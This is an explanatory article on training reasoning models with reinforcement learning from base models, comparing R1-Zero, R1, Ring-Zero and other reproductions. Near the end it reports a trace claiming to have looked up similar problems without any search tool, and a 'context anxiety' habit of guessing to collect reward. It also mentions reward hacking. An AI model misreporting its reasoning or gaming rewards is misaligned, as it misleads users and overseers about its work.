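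The change to clipping addresses a loss of variety in the model's answers. During the plain run, the answers to some questions became almost identical, which left GRPO with little to compare. The team traced this partly to the upper clipping limit. With the usual range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its contribution, while a token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back the rare tokens that might start a new line of reasoning. The team raised the upper range to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because widening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

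DeepSeek's settings fit this diagnosis. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clipping range of 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero. That range allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold. DeepSeek's researchers warn that a lower value cuts off learning from many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable. The usual value is 0.2, so any reproduction that started from it differed noticeably from DeepSeek's setup.

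The last change in the table brought the largest gain, eight points. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and GRPO learns nothing from those questions. So the team sampled extra questions and discarded any whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, until the batch was full. The eight points do not measure the effect of this change alone, because it was added on top of the other four.

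Hu and colleagues took a different route and ended up at nearly the same score. They used PPO, which needs a value model, and rewarded only correct answers, with no KL penalty and no format reward. They also chose settings for PPO that reduce the advantage of each token to a simple difference:

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction of it from the text so far. If the value model predicts 0.3 and the answer is right, the next token gets an advantage of 0.7. A common alternative setting that relies more on the value model's later predictions made training slower and less stable. That matches DeepSeek's experience that PPO works about as well as GRPO after tuning.

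The choice of problems mattered more. Progress soon levelled off when Hu and colleagues trained on only the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Their final collection had about 129,000 problems, and the last 100 of 1,200 training steps used only the roughly 13,000 that the model solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But the number of steps is a poor measure of compute here, because each step used 8,192 new answers in their run and 512 in DeepSeek's. Their model generated about 9.8 million answers in total, while a run ten times as long with 512 answers per step would generate about 6.1 million.

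Open-Reasoner-Zero repeats the comparison between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 on another base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Without any instruction tuning, it scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 69.2%.

### One recipe on ten base models

Most early reproductions used Qwen2.5, which may be an unusually favourable starting point. According to Zeng and colleagues, its base models already follow instructions well. They therefore tested models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek as well as Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, using the same algorithm and settings. The weaker models got simpler prompts, because complex ones often made their training unstable.

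All ten models improved their average score across six mathematics tests. The gains ranged from 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 22.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mistral-Small-24B gained almost as much, from 27.6% to 49.6%, so the method also works outside the Qwen family.

But the averages don't show which kinds of problems each model improved on. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but made no progress on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model, went from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME. The training recipe was essentially the same, so the difference must come mostly from the base models. Mistral-7B was the least convincing success. Its average rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, but many of its answers hit the length limit, and these contained incoherent text in a mix of languages.

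The difficulty of the training problems had to suit the model. Zeng and colleagues compared training on an easy, a medium and a hard set. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hard set its training collapsed, with answers growing longer and accuracy not improving. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern and did worst when trained on the easy set.

A zero-RL run can fail because the base model is too weak for the problems, even if the algorithm works as intended. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a group provides no learning signal if its answers are all wrong or all right. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in a hundred attempts, and training samples eight answers per question. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so the model learns from only about one question in thirteen. If the problems are too easy, most groups are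 entirely right, and the model again learns from few questions.

Strict formatting rules can cause a similar failure. In one experiment, an answer that did not put its result in a box scored −1, even if the result was correct. Llama-3.1-8B could not reliably follow this rule at the start. Its answers rapidly grew longer without a matching gain in accuracy, and training eventually collapsed. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the rule from the beginning, ended up worse with the penalty than without it. Hu and colleagues also found format rewards unnecessary, because their base models learned the expected structure from the accuracy reward alone.

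### When fine-tuning first helps and when it hurts

An obvious remedy for base models that struggle with instructions is a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-Small-24B, using about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. They started reinforcement learning from the model after 0, 100 and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

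The fine-tuned versions were much more accurate at first, but during reinforcement learning the version without fine-tuning overtook them and reached a higher final accuracy with longer answers. Versions fine-tuned for 500 steps reached a lower maximum accuracy than those fine-tuned for 100. The fine-tuned versions checked results and tried alternatives less often.

This is some of the best direct evidence for DeepSeek's hypothesis that human-defined patterns can limit exploration, but it comes from one model and one kind of example. The example solutions were short and conventional, so the model may have learned to stop early, which reinforcement learning then had to undo.

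Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces seems to have the opposite effect. Xiaomi trained its 7-billion-parameter base model in two ways, and Kou and colleagues tested both versions on MATH-500. The version trained with zero RL scored 76.4%. The other scored 85.6% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces and 87.6% after further training with reinforcement learning. Leaving out demonstrations was therefore better than fine-tuning on short solutions in the case Zeng and colleagues studied, but not better than starting with good long ones.

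Training on demonstrations is also much faster when they cover the task. In a small pilot reported in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), 15 steps of GRPO moved a base model only from 31.1% to 31.4%, while fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised it to 78.5%. Fifteen steps are far too few to show that zero RL fails, since the successful runs took hundreds or thousands.

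Some researchers now start from a base model for a different reason, to get a clean experiment. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to three base models with 8 billion weights each, from Meta, Alibaba and the independent Apertus project, because fine-tuning them first would change the weights from which reinforcement learning starts.

### Ring-Zero and the trillion-weight run

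In July 2026, Tang and colleagues reported the first detailed study of zero RL on a model with a trillion weights. The base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, uses 63 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion in R1-Zero. They ran all their experiments on 320 Nvidia H200 chips and trained the model in four phases.

The first phase is zero RL in the usual sense. The group size, the two rewards and the advantages are the same as for R1-Zero, but the objective handles clipping differently:

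$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} w_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t}), \qquad w_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t},\,5)$$

In PPO and GRPO, a token stops contributing once its probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ has moved too far in the rewarded direction. With this method, every token keeps contributing, but its weight $w_{i,t}$ is capped, and training treats the capped weight as a constant. This helps rare tokens most. Tang and colleagues argue that a base model seldom writes out its reasoning step by step, so training has to amplify the few tokens that lead it to do so.

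The sum is also not divided by the length of the answer, so long correct answers count for more than short ones. The researchers wanted this at the start because base models tend to answer briefly. They began with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. They also switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps.

By the end of this phase the answers were accurate but full of repetition. In the second phase, which the researchers call self-distillation, they had the model write several answers to each question and kept the shortest correct one. The model then marked redundant passages in that answer for removal, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened answers. This resembles the loop in Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR*, except that a full round of reinforcement learning produced the solutions.

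The third phase was more reinforcement learning, but it dropped the KL penalty and divided each answer's contribution by its length to stop answers from growing longer. The fourth phase trained the model to work with budgets of about 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, which a user selects through the system prompt.

The results table includes AIME 2026 and two harder tests, a Harvard–MIT competition (HMMT) from February 2026 and IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers:

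| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first RL stage | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| after self-distillation | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| second RL stage | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| third RL stage, largest budget | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 89.8% | 72.7% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | 94.6% | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.3% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
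| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.4% | 92.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.0% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 87.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

Tang and colleagues call their model comparable to frontier models. That is fair on AIME 2026, although their model beats only one of the eight it is compared with. On HMMT, it trails GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by more than 18 points. The table leaves out the base model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how many of the points came from that training.

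With the medium budget, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2026, and its answers averaged about 8,100 tokens. The largest budget raised the score by only 0.6 points and used more than two and a half times as many tokens. With the smallest budget, the score fell to 68.8%.

Only the 84.2% score comes from zero RL as DeepSeek practised it. The later stages start from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, though on its own answers rather than people's. The reward also changed. Matching rules became unreliable on the harder problems in later stages because a correct answer could take many forms, so the researchers replaced them with a judge, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compares each response with the reference answer. This judge is instruction-tuned, so the training depended on a model that had learned to follow human instructions. DeepSeek had found judges of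 this type fairly resistant to reward hacking.

### What kept the large run from collapsing

Zero RL at this scale ran into a numerical problem. Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Converting the model's raw scores into probabilities involves an exponential function, which magnifies the difference. An error of 0.1 in a raw score changes the ratio between two probabilities by about 10%.

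Amplifying rare tokens also amplifies these errors. When Tang and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 104 billion weights, and ignored the mismatch, the reward crashed within about 800 steps. IcePop, an existing method that restricts the ratio of new to old probabilities, delayed the crash until about step 2,700. Tang and colleagues instead computed the new probability with the training program and the old one with the program that had generated the answer. The ratio then reflects the true difference between the two, and training remained stable. They also switched the most sensitive calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which removed sudden jumps in the training loss.

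The KL penalty was necessary in this setup. Without it, the gap between the two programs kept growing, the answers lost their variety and the reward collapsed. Hu and colleagues, however, had found that training went best with no penalty. One likely reason for the difference is that they generated new answers for every update of the model, while Tang and colleagues made many updates from each batch and used an objective that makes learning faster but less stable. So the penalty may be a safeguard against a particular kind of instability rather than a general requirement of zero RL.

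The researchers also had to fix the format reward. When the rule required only reasoning tags, the model learned to write endless garbled text after its answer. The problem disappeared once they also required tags around the answer and an immediate stop after them. This is consistent with the results on Llama, where a model that could not yet follow the format rule lost credit for correct answers.

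The researchers tested all these fixes on the 104-billion-parameter model because repeating the trillion-parameter run with one fix removed would have been too expensive. They used the same fixes on the larger model, and its training was stable, but the claim that it would have collapsed without them is an inference.

Ant Group's Ring-Zero adds to the evidence that longer answers are partly a product of the training objective. In the first phase, the model's answers grew longer even on simple questions it already solved. When the researchers raised the smaller model's limit from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its answers nearly doubled in length but the reward barely changed. Dividing each answer's loss by its length kept answer length constant. The ByteDance team saw the opposite. Dividing by length produced bloated answers, and weighting all tokens equally restrained them. The two teams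 implemented equal weighting differently, since ByteDance divided by the total number of tokens in the group and Ant Group did not divide at all. The effect also depends on whether a model's long answers tend to be right or wrong, so neither rule can be said to lengthen answers in general.

### Larger models and borrowed traces

Larger base models usually gained more from the method. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, AIME 2024 scores after training rose from 1.0% at 0.5 billion weights to 3.5% at 1.5 billion, 17.9% at 7 billion and 48.1% at 32 billion. Ant Group's two models extend this pattern. After each model's first RL stage, the 104-billion-weight model scored 71.2% and the trillion-weight model, trained for fewer steps, scored 89.1%.

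The figures from Tang and colleagues do not support their conclusion that a larger model helps more on harder tests. Their larger model leads the smaller one by 17.9 points on AIME 2024 and by 21.5 on HMMT February 2025, but by only 15.9 on HMMT February 2026, the hardest of the six shared tests for both models. A larger model does not always score higher, either. With the recipe of Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B reached 13.1% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 15.6%.

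Smaller models can reach high scores more effectively through distillation than through reinforcement learning. In distillation, a model trains on the reasoning traces of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning took the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024. A second copy, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces instead, reached 72.6%, apparently on the same test, according to the comparison in *Ring-Zero*. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. With 100,000 traces from the trillion-weight model, Tang and colleagues raised the score to 78.4%.

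They found a similar gap with their own smaller model. After thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 71.2% on AIME 2024. When they instead fine-tuned the same base model on traces from the trillion-parameter model, it scored 86.2%, not far below the larger model's 89.1%.

Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning disappears on the easier problems of MATH-500, where Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B and 91.4% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The smaller model can solve many of these problems on its own, so reinforcement learning has correct solutions to reinforce. On AIME its attempts mostly fail, and a stronger model can supply solutions that it would rarely find.

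Distillation needs a teacher, but developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to copy from. They have to use another method, and reinforcement learning is one option. Ring-Zero also suggests that the teacher need not be a different model. The researchers selected and shortened the trillion-weight base model's own best answers, then trained the base model on them. It scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, almost four points more than the model that had written the answers.

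## What is gained and lost by leaving out human-written reasoning?

R1-Zero could solve hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was often difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model, this time with supervised fine-tuning. They tested it after every stage, so its scores show what R1-Zero lacked and where R1-Zero remained better.

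### How DeepSeek made its cold-start examples

A cold start is a small round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins. For R1, the traces came from R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers collected thousands of questions and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetitive text or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the remaining traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results.

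DeepSeek-V3, the company's conventional chat model, edited the traces further. It translated reasoning that was not in the language of the question, and it added a short solution for the user after the reasoning, where R1-Zero had given only the final answer.

The researchers preferred traces in which the model first works to understand the problem, reasons in the first person and checks the result. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. The researchers chose this voice mainly for commercial reasons, because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but they warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much. They attribute the vivid style mostly to their own design choices, not to human-like intelligence in the model.

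*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a long study of R1's reasoning, cautions that the model's human-like patterns may come largely from its selected and corrected training data. In one trace, for example, R1 has to add two bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. It writes that it is not very confident with such problems, gets 3, and then reconsiders the wording three times before answering 3. R1-Zero's traces are better evidence than R1's of what reinforcement learning produces, because nobody edited them before the model learned from them.

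### The scores, stage by stage

After the cold start, DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. They then returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

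The table shows the scores after each of these stages. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL stage | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
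| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning most clearly improves instruction following. The cold start alone raised the IF-Eval score from R1-Zero's 46.6% to 71.7%, and the first round of reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Editing code in several languages improved most after the second round of fine-tuning, which included software engineering examples.

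AlpacaEval may exaggerate how bad R1-Zero was at open-ended requests. The test gives its judge, a language model, only the text after the reasoning, where R1-Zero had never learned to write a proper response. The largest gain on AlpacaEval, from 62.1% to 87.6%, came in the last round of reinforcement learning, which used the reward models. Fine-tuning on examples is therefore only one way to make a reasoning model more generally useful.

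### Did human-style reasoning make the model worse?

After the cold start, the model did worse than R1-Zero in mathematics and science. It scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, and was 30 points behind on CNMO and almost 10 behind on GPQA Diamond. These gaps may suggest that the conversational, human style made the model reason worse, but they don't prove it.

However, the cold-start model was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, so its 59.0% on AIME is not a decline from R1-Zero's 77.9%. The base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand examples raised its score to 59.0%, whereas R1-Zero reached its score through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the gap to the small number of cold-start examples. The second round of fine-tuning supports this explanation, because the same base model reached 78.1%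 on AIME after training on the 800,000 examples.

The inference is also weaker because the examples were R1-Zero's own solutions in new wording. The comparison is between a model that learned by trial and error and one that copied a few thousand edited samples of that model's solutions, so it doesn't test human reasoning against machine reasoning.

In programming, the cold-start model did better than R1-Zero on competition problems, scoring 57.5% against 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and earning a higher Codeforces rating. It did worse on two tests of practical software work, scoring 6.7% against 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot and 39.6% against 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain on competition problems may reflect better-formatted code, but if the cold-start model's style damaged reasoning in general, it should have lowered those scores too.

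Fine-tuning itself seems to hurt performance, whatever the tone of the examples. On SimpleQA, the two versions tested right after fine-tuning scored lower than the three tested right after reinforcement learning. The same was true on C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, where scores were 85.7% and 86.4% after fine-tuning and about 92% or more after reinforcement learning. Both tests mostly measure knowledge, so the tone of the reasoning probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

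The final R1 beats R1-Zero on 15 of the 21 measures in DeepSeek's comparison. R1-Zero scores higher on the other six, but by a large margin only on CNMO (88.1% to 78.8%) and GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%). The small cold-start set is a poor explanation for these two gaps, since R1 later learned from 800,000 examples.

Human editing could be responsible, but R1's training also differed in other ways. It took about 41,000 chip-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. It also limited answers to 32,768 tokens, and R1-Zero's accuracy had jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit to 65,536. Finally, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for consistent language, helpfulness and harmlessness, not just correct answers.

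A fair test would be to fine-tune one copy of the base model on R1-Zero's raw traces and another on the edited ones, then give both the same reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the accuracy a model later reached, but they used short conventional solutions, so they did not make this comparison. DeepSeek's researchers leave the question open, writing that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

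### An outside test on unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to new problems instead of relying on memorised knowledge. A week after DeepSeek presented the two models, the foundation's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared them on these puzzles. R1-Zero solved 14% of them using around 11,000 tokens per puzzle, while R1 solved about 15% using around 6,000. In this test, leaving out fine-tuning made little difference to accuracy but nearly doubled the amount of text.

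The testers also found almost no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning, although DeepSeek had reported that it was hard to read. They point out that the puzzles resemble the mathematics and programming problems R1-Zero was trained on. Its reasoning may be harder to follow on other kinds of questions.

According to one analysis, R1-Zero is more important than R1 because it shows a way to improve models without waiting for people to produce training data. Its three conclusions from the results are that a model can reason accurately and legibly without supervised fine-tuning where answers are easy to check, that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop its own specialised language for a domain, and that fine-tuning is still necessary for reasoning that works across many domains.

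The evidence for these claims is uneven. Two models that both fail on about 85% of the puzzles could easily get similar scores for different reasons, so the near tie is weak evidence of how well zero RL would work on such puzzles with more training. OpenAI's o1 solved up to 35% in the same comparison, and a preview of o3 solved up to 87.5%. The analysis gives no example of a specialised language, and the finding that R1-Zero's text was coherent is not evidence of one. The claim about other domains fits R1-Zero's poor scores on IF-Eval and AlpacaEval, although R1's final stage suggests that reinforcement learning with other rewards can provide some of the needed improvement.

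### Why the models mix languages

R1-Zero's accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can write the steps in any language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models, as one would expect, mix languages in the intermediate steps but mostly answer in the language of the question. They also mix languages more on harder tasks.

DeepSeek's researchers suspect that R1-Zero mixes languages because of its base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned mainly from Chinese and English text, so at many points in a solution it can continue in either language. If an answer that switches languages is correct, GRPO makes everything in it more likely, including the switch.

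To discourage this in R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

Both counts cover only the reasoning trace. A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets a reward of 0.95, which DeepSeek adds to the other rewards, including 1 for a correct answer. Writing 5% of the words in another language therefore lowers the language reward by 0.05, but the expected total still rises if doing so raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

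GRPO can make the language penalty much stronger than it looks, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, but 12 are entirely in the target language and 4 are only 80% in it. The mean language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the consistent answers get an advantage of about +0.58 and the mixed ones about −1.73, a gap of 2.3. If half the answers were wrong, the standard deviation would be around 0.5, and the same difference in language would change an answer's advantage by only about 0.4. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model already solves.

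### What it costs to reason in one language

DeepSeek's researchers tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from R1's training examples. During reinforcement learning, the model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in programming. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer readable text. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the reward would have affected the accuracy of R1-Zero, a far larger model that had never learned from cleaned-up traces.

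An independent test complicates DeepSeek's account of the problem. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave both models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and in English. Neither model switched languages on the English versions. On the Chinese versions, R1 switched on more problems than R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 not to:

| Chinese version of MATH-500 | R1-Zero | R1 |
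|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one switch | 10.9% | 27.1% |
| Switches per problem, on average | 0.21 | 4.39 |
| Tokens not in the language of the question | 0.82% | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's report. They always took the most probable next token, while DeepSeek samples at random and so sometimes picks less likely ones.

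The last row of the table suggests another explanation. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the right language, and by that measure R1 is more consistent. The figures work out to roughly 60 foreign tokens per switch for R1-Zero and fewer than 3 for R1. R1 apparently drops single English terms into Chinese sentences, which barely lowers its reward. R1-Zero rarely switches, but when it does, it stays in the other language for longer.

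Li and colleagues identify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the stage that triggers language mixing. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's models, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, compared with 14.8% for the base model Qwen2.5-32B and 8.8% for its instruction-tuned version. In a separate training run, mixing became more common over time, and answers that mixed languages were right more often than others in the same group.

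R1-Zero doesn't fit this account well. Its only training after the base model was reinforcement learning, yet it switched languages on 10.9% of problems, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's 8.4%. Verifiable rewards allow language mixing, but the amount must also depend on the base model and the details of training.

Mixing languages may sometimes help. In Chinese, for example, the usual words for a mathematically "undefined" result are ambiguous and take two tokens each, while the English word takes one. When Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from using English tokens on the Chinese MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination. The researchers suggest that switching to English was a mistake on these questions because the model had seen them mostly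 in Chinese.

Part of the 5.6-point loss may come from the restriction itself. Blocking a model's most likely next word forces it to continue with a less likely one, which can by itself harm its reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because the model could adapt during training, and there the loss in mathematics disappeared. The two experiments used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Li and colleagues also found a gain of 2.9 points when a small classifier helped guide when the model switched languages, which suggests that neither free mixing nor a strict ban is ideal.

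### Ring-Zero's human-sounding traces

DeepSeek used human editors and an extra reward to make R1 readable. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-weight Ring-Zero model developed clearly structured reasoning without either. They prompted the model only to reason step by step, and the format reward depended only on the tags around the reasoning and the answer. The model divided its traces into numbered steps with headings, compared methods and checked its results. Their smaller model, with 104 billion weights, needed a specially designed reward to do this.

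Tang and colleagues conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they tested only two models from one family, so they cannot say at what size the rewards become unnecessary or whether the same would happen with another company's base model.

The traces also sound human. The model writes "brain fart" when it flags a possible error, "wing it" before guessing, and "Genius Idea" as the heading of one of its steps. It occasionally swears. The researchers think these expressions come from internet forums in the pretraining data. Evidently, a model trained without demonstrations can still sound human, because its base model was pretrained on a great deal of informal human writing.

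R1-Zero avoids "I" and did not develop this voice to the same degree, so the style of a zero-RL model varies with its starting point and training. Style also varies among reasoning models in general. Marjanović and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

To measure clarity, Tang and colleagues compared traces from their model, Ring-Zero, with those of four others, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on 90 AIME problems. A judge looked at two traces for the same problem, in random order, and chose the one that was easier to follow. It considered whether each step followed from the last, whether the trace gave reasons and whether it contained invented claims. Ring-Zero won clearly against all four.

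The judge was a language model, though, so the comparison does not establish the researchers' claim that human readers find the traces easier to understand. A language model may favour headings and numbered steps more than a mathematician would. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of zero RL, because training also included self-distillation on shortened solutions. That stage probably helps explain why Ring-Zero used about 6,400 tokens on AIME problems that all five models solved, less than half as many as the others.

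Tang and colleagues also used distillation to test the quality of the reasoning, on the theory that a weaker model learns more from clearer reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B reached 74.5% after training on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's traces, compared with 70.0% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that Ring-Zero's traces are good training data, but Ring-Zero is also better at math than DeepSeek-R1, so clarity may not explain the difference.

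A tidy trace can still be a poor account of how the model got its answer. In one published example, a bride's father hands her ten red and ten white roses in random order. She steps towards the church for each red rose and away from it for each white one. At the start of the trace, the model states that she enters if she gets ten steps ahead. That would require the first ten roses to be red, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. The trace ends with 10/11, the probability that she gets at least one step ahead at some point. The model may have corrected its definition in one of the steps omitted from the published version, but a reader could not tell that from the headings alone.

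In another example, the model checks the volume of a tank by "looking up similar problems", though Tang and colleagues describe no search tool in its training. The phrase most likely comes from people who really did look something up, and here it falsely reassures the reader. Marjanović and colleagues found a related problem in R1, which often expresses confidence in a step and then immediately re-examines it. They conclude that such remarks do not reflect real monitoring of R1's progress.

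The rewards also affect how the model writes. When Ring-Zero's reasoning gets very long, it sometimes gives up and guesses, a behaviour the researchers call "context anxiety". On a question about counting triangles, it cited "the time I've invested" and settled on an educated guess. The wording sounds human, but the behaviour makes sense as a response to training, since an unfinished answer gets no reward and a guess is occasionally right.

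### Whether developers still use a cold start

Training reports published in 2025 and 2026 show both approaches, and the choice mostly depends on the model's purpose. Groups studying reinforcement learning start from the base model, as Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo did in 2025. *Structure Over Scale* did the same in 2026 to keep its experiment clean. Developers of general-use models have good reasons to fine-tune on reasoning traces first, as DeepSeek did with R1. Xiaomi tried both approaches on its 7-billion-parameter model, and Kou and colleagues found that the version that began with fine-tuning did better in their tests.

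*DeepSeek-R1* added supervised training partly to make the model's output readable. Another reason is that many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no reliable automatic check, and training against a reward model encourages reward hacking. For these tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* relied on supervised examples made with human annotation and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the researchers used preference rewards only in the final 400.

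Ring-Zero combines the two approaches by placing self-distillation between rounds of reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues added that stage to shorten the model's repetitive answers and clear the numerical errors that had built up during the first round.

R1 and Ring-Zero both use zero RL as a source of reasoning traces for later fine-tuning. DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite the traces, while Ant Group had the model shorten its own. Both companies could avoid the expense of having people write thousands of solutions and still decide what the examples should look like before training the next model on them.

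## Did reinforcement learning invent reflection, or inherit it?

Ring-Zero's slang evidently came from its pretraining data. The origin of a more useful habit, which DeepSeek's researchers call reflection, is harder to trace. As training went on, R1-Zero more often stopped in the middle of a solution, reconsidered a step and tried another approach. DeepSeek's researchers present this as a strategy the model developed without anyone teaching it, but other researchers have since found the same habit in the base model.

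### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence is a single transcript. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on a problem about the equation

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

where $a$ is greater than 1 and the task is to find the sum of the real solutions. The model squares both sides twice and reaches $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. The researchers add that this was an aha moment for them too.

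In the excerpt, the model's interruption of its own solution is more impressive than the mathematics. The equation it had reached was correct, and its second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did. The excerpt ends before the model gives an answer, so it is unclear whether starting over helped. Still, the model was not prompted to reconsider anything or directly rewarded for doing so.

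DeepSeek's researchers also counted how often ten words appeared in R1-Zero's answers during training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". These became more common, and the use of "wait" rose suddenly at one point, which the researchers take as a distinct change in how the model reasons.

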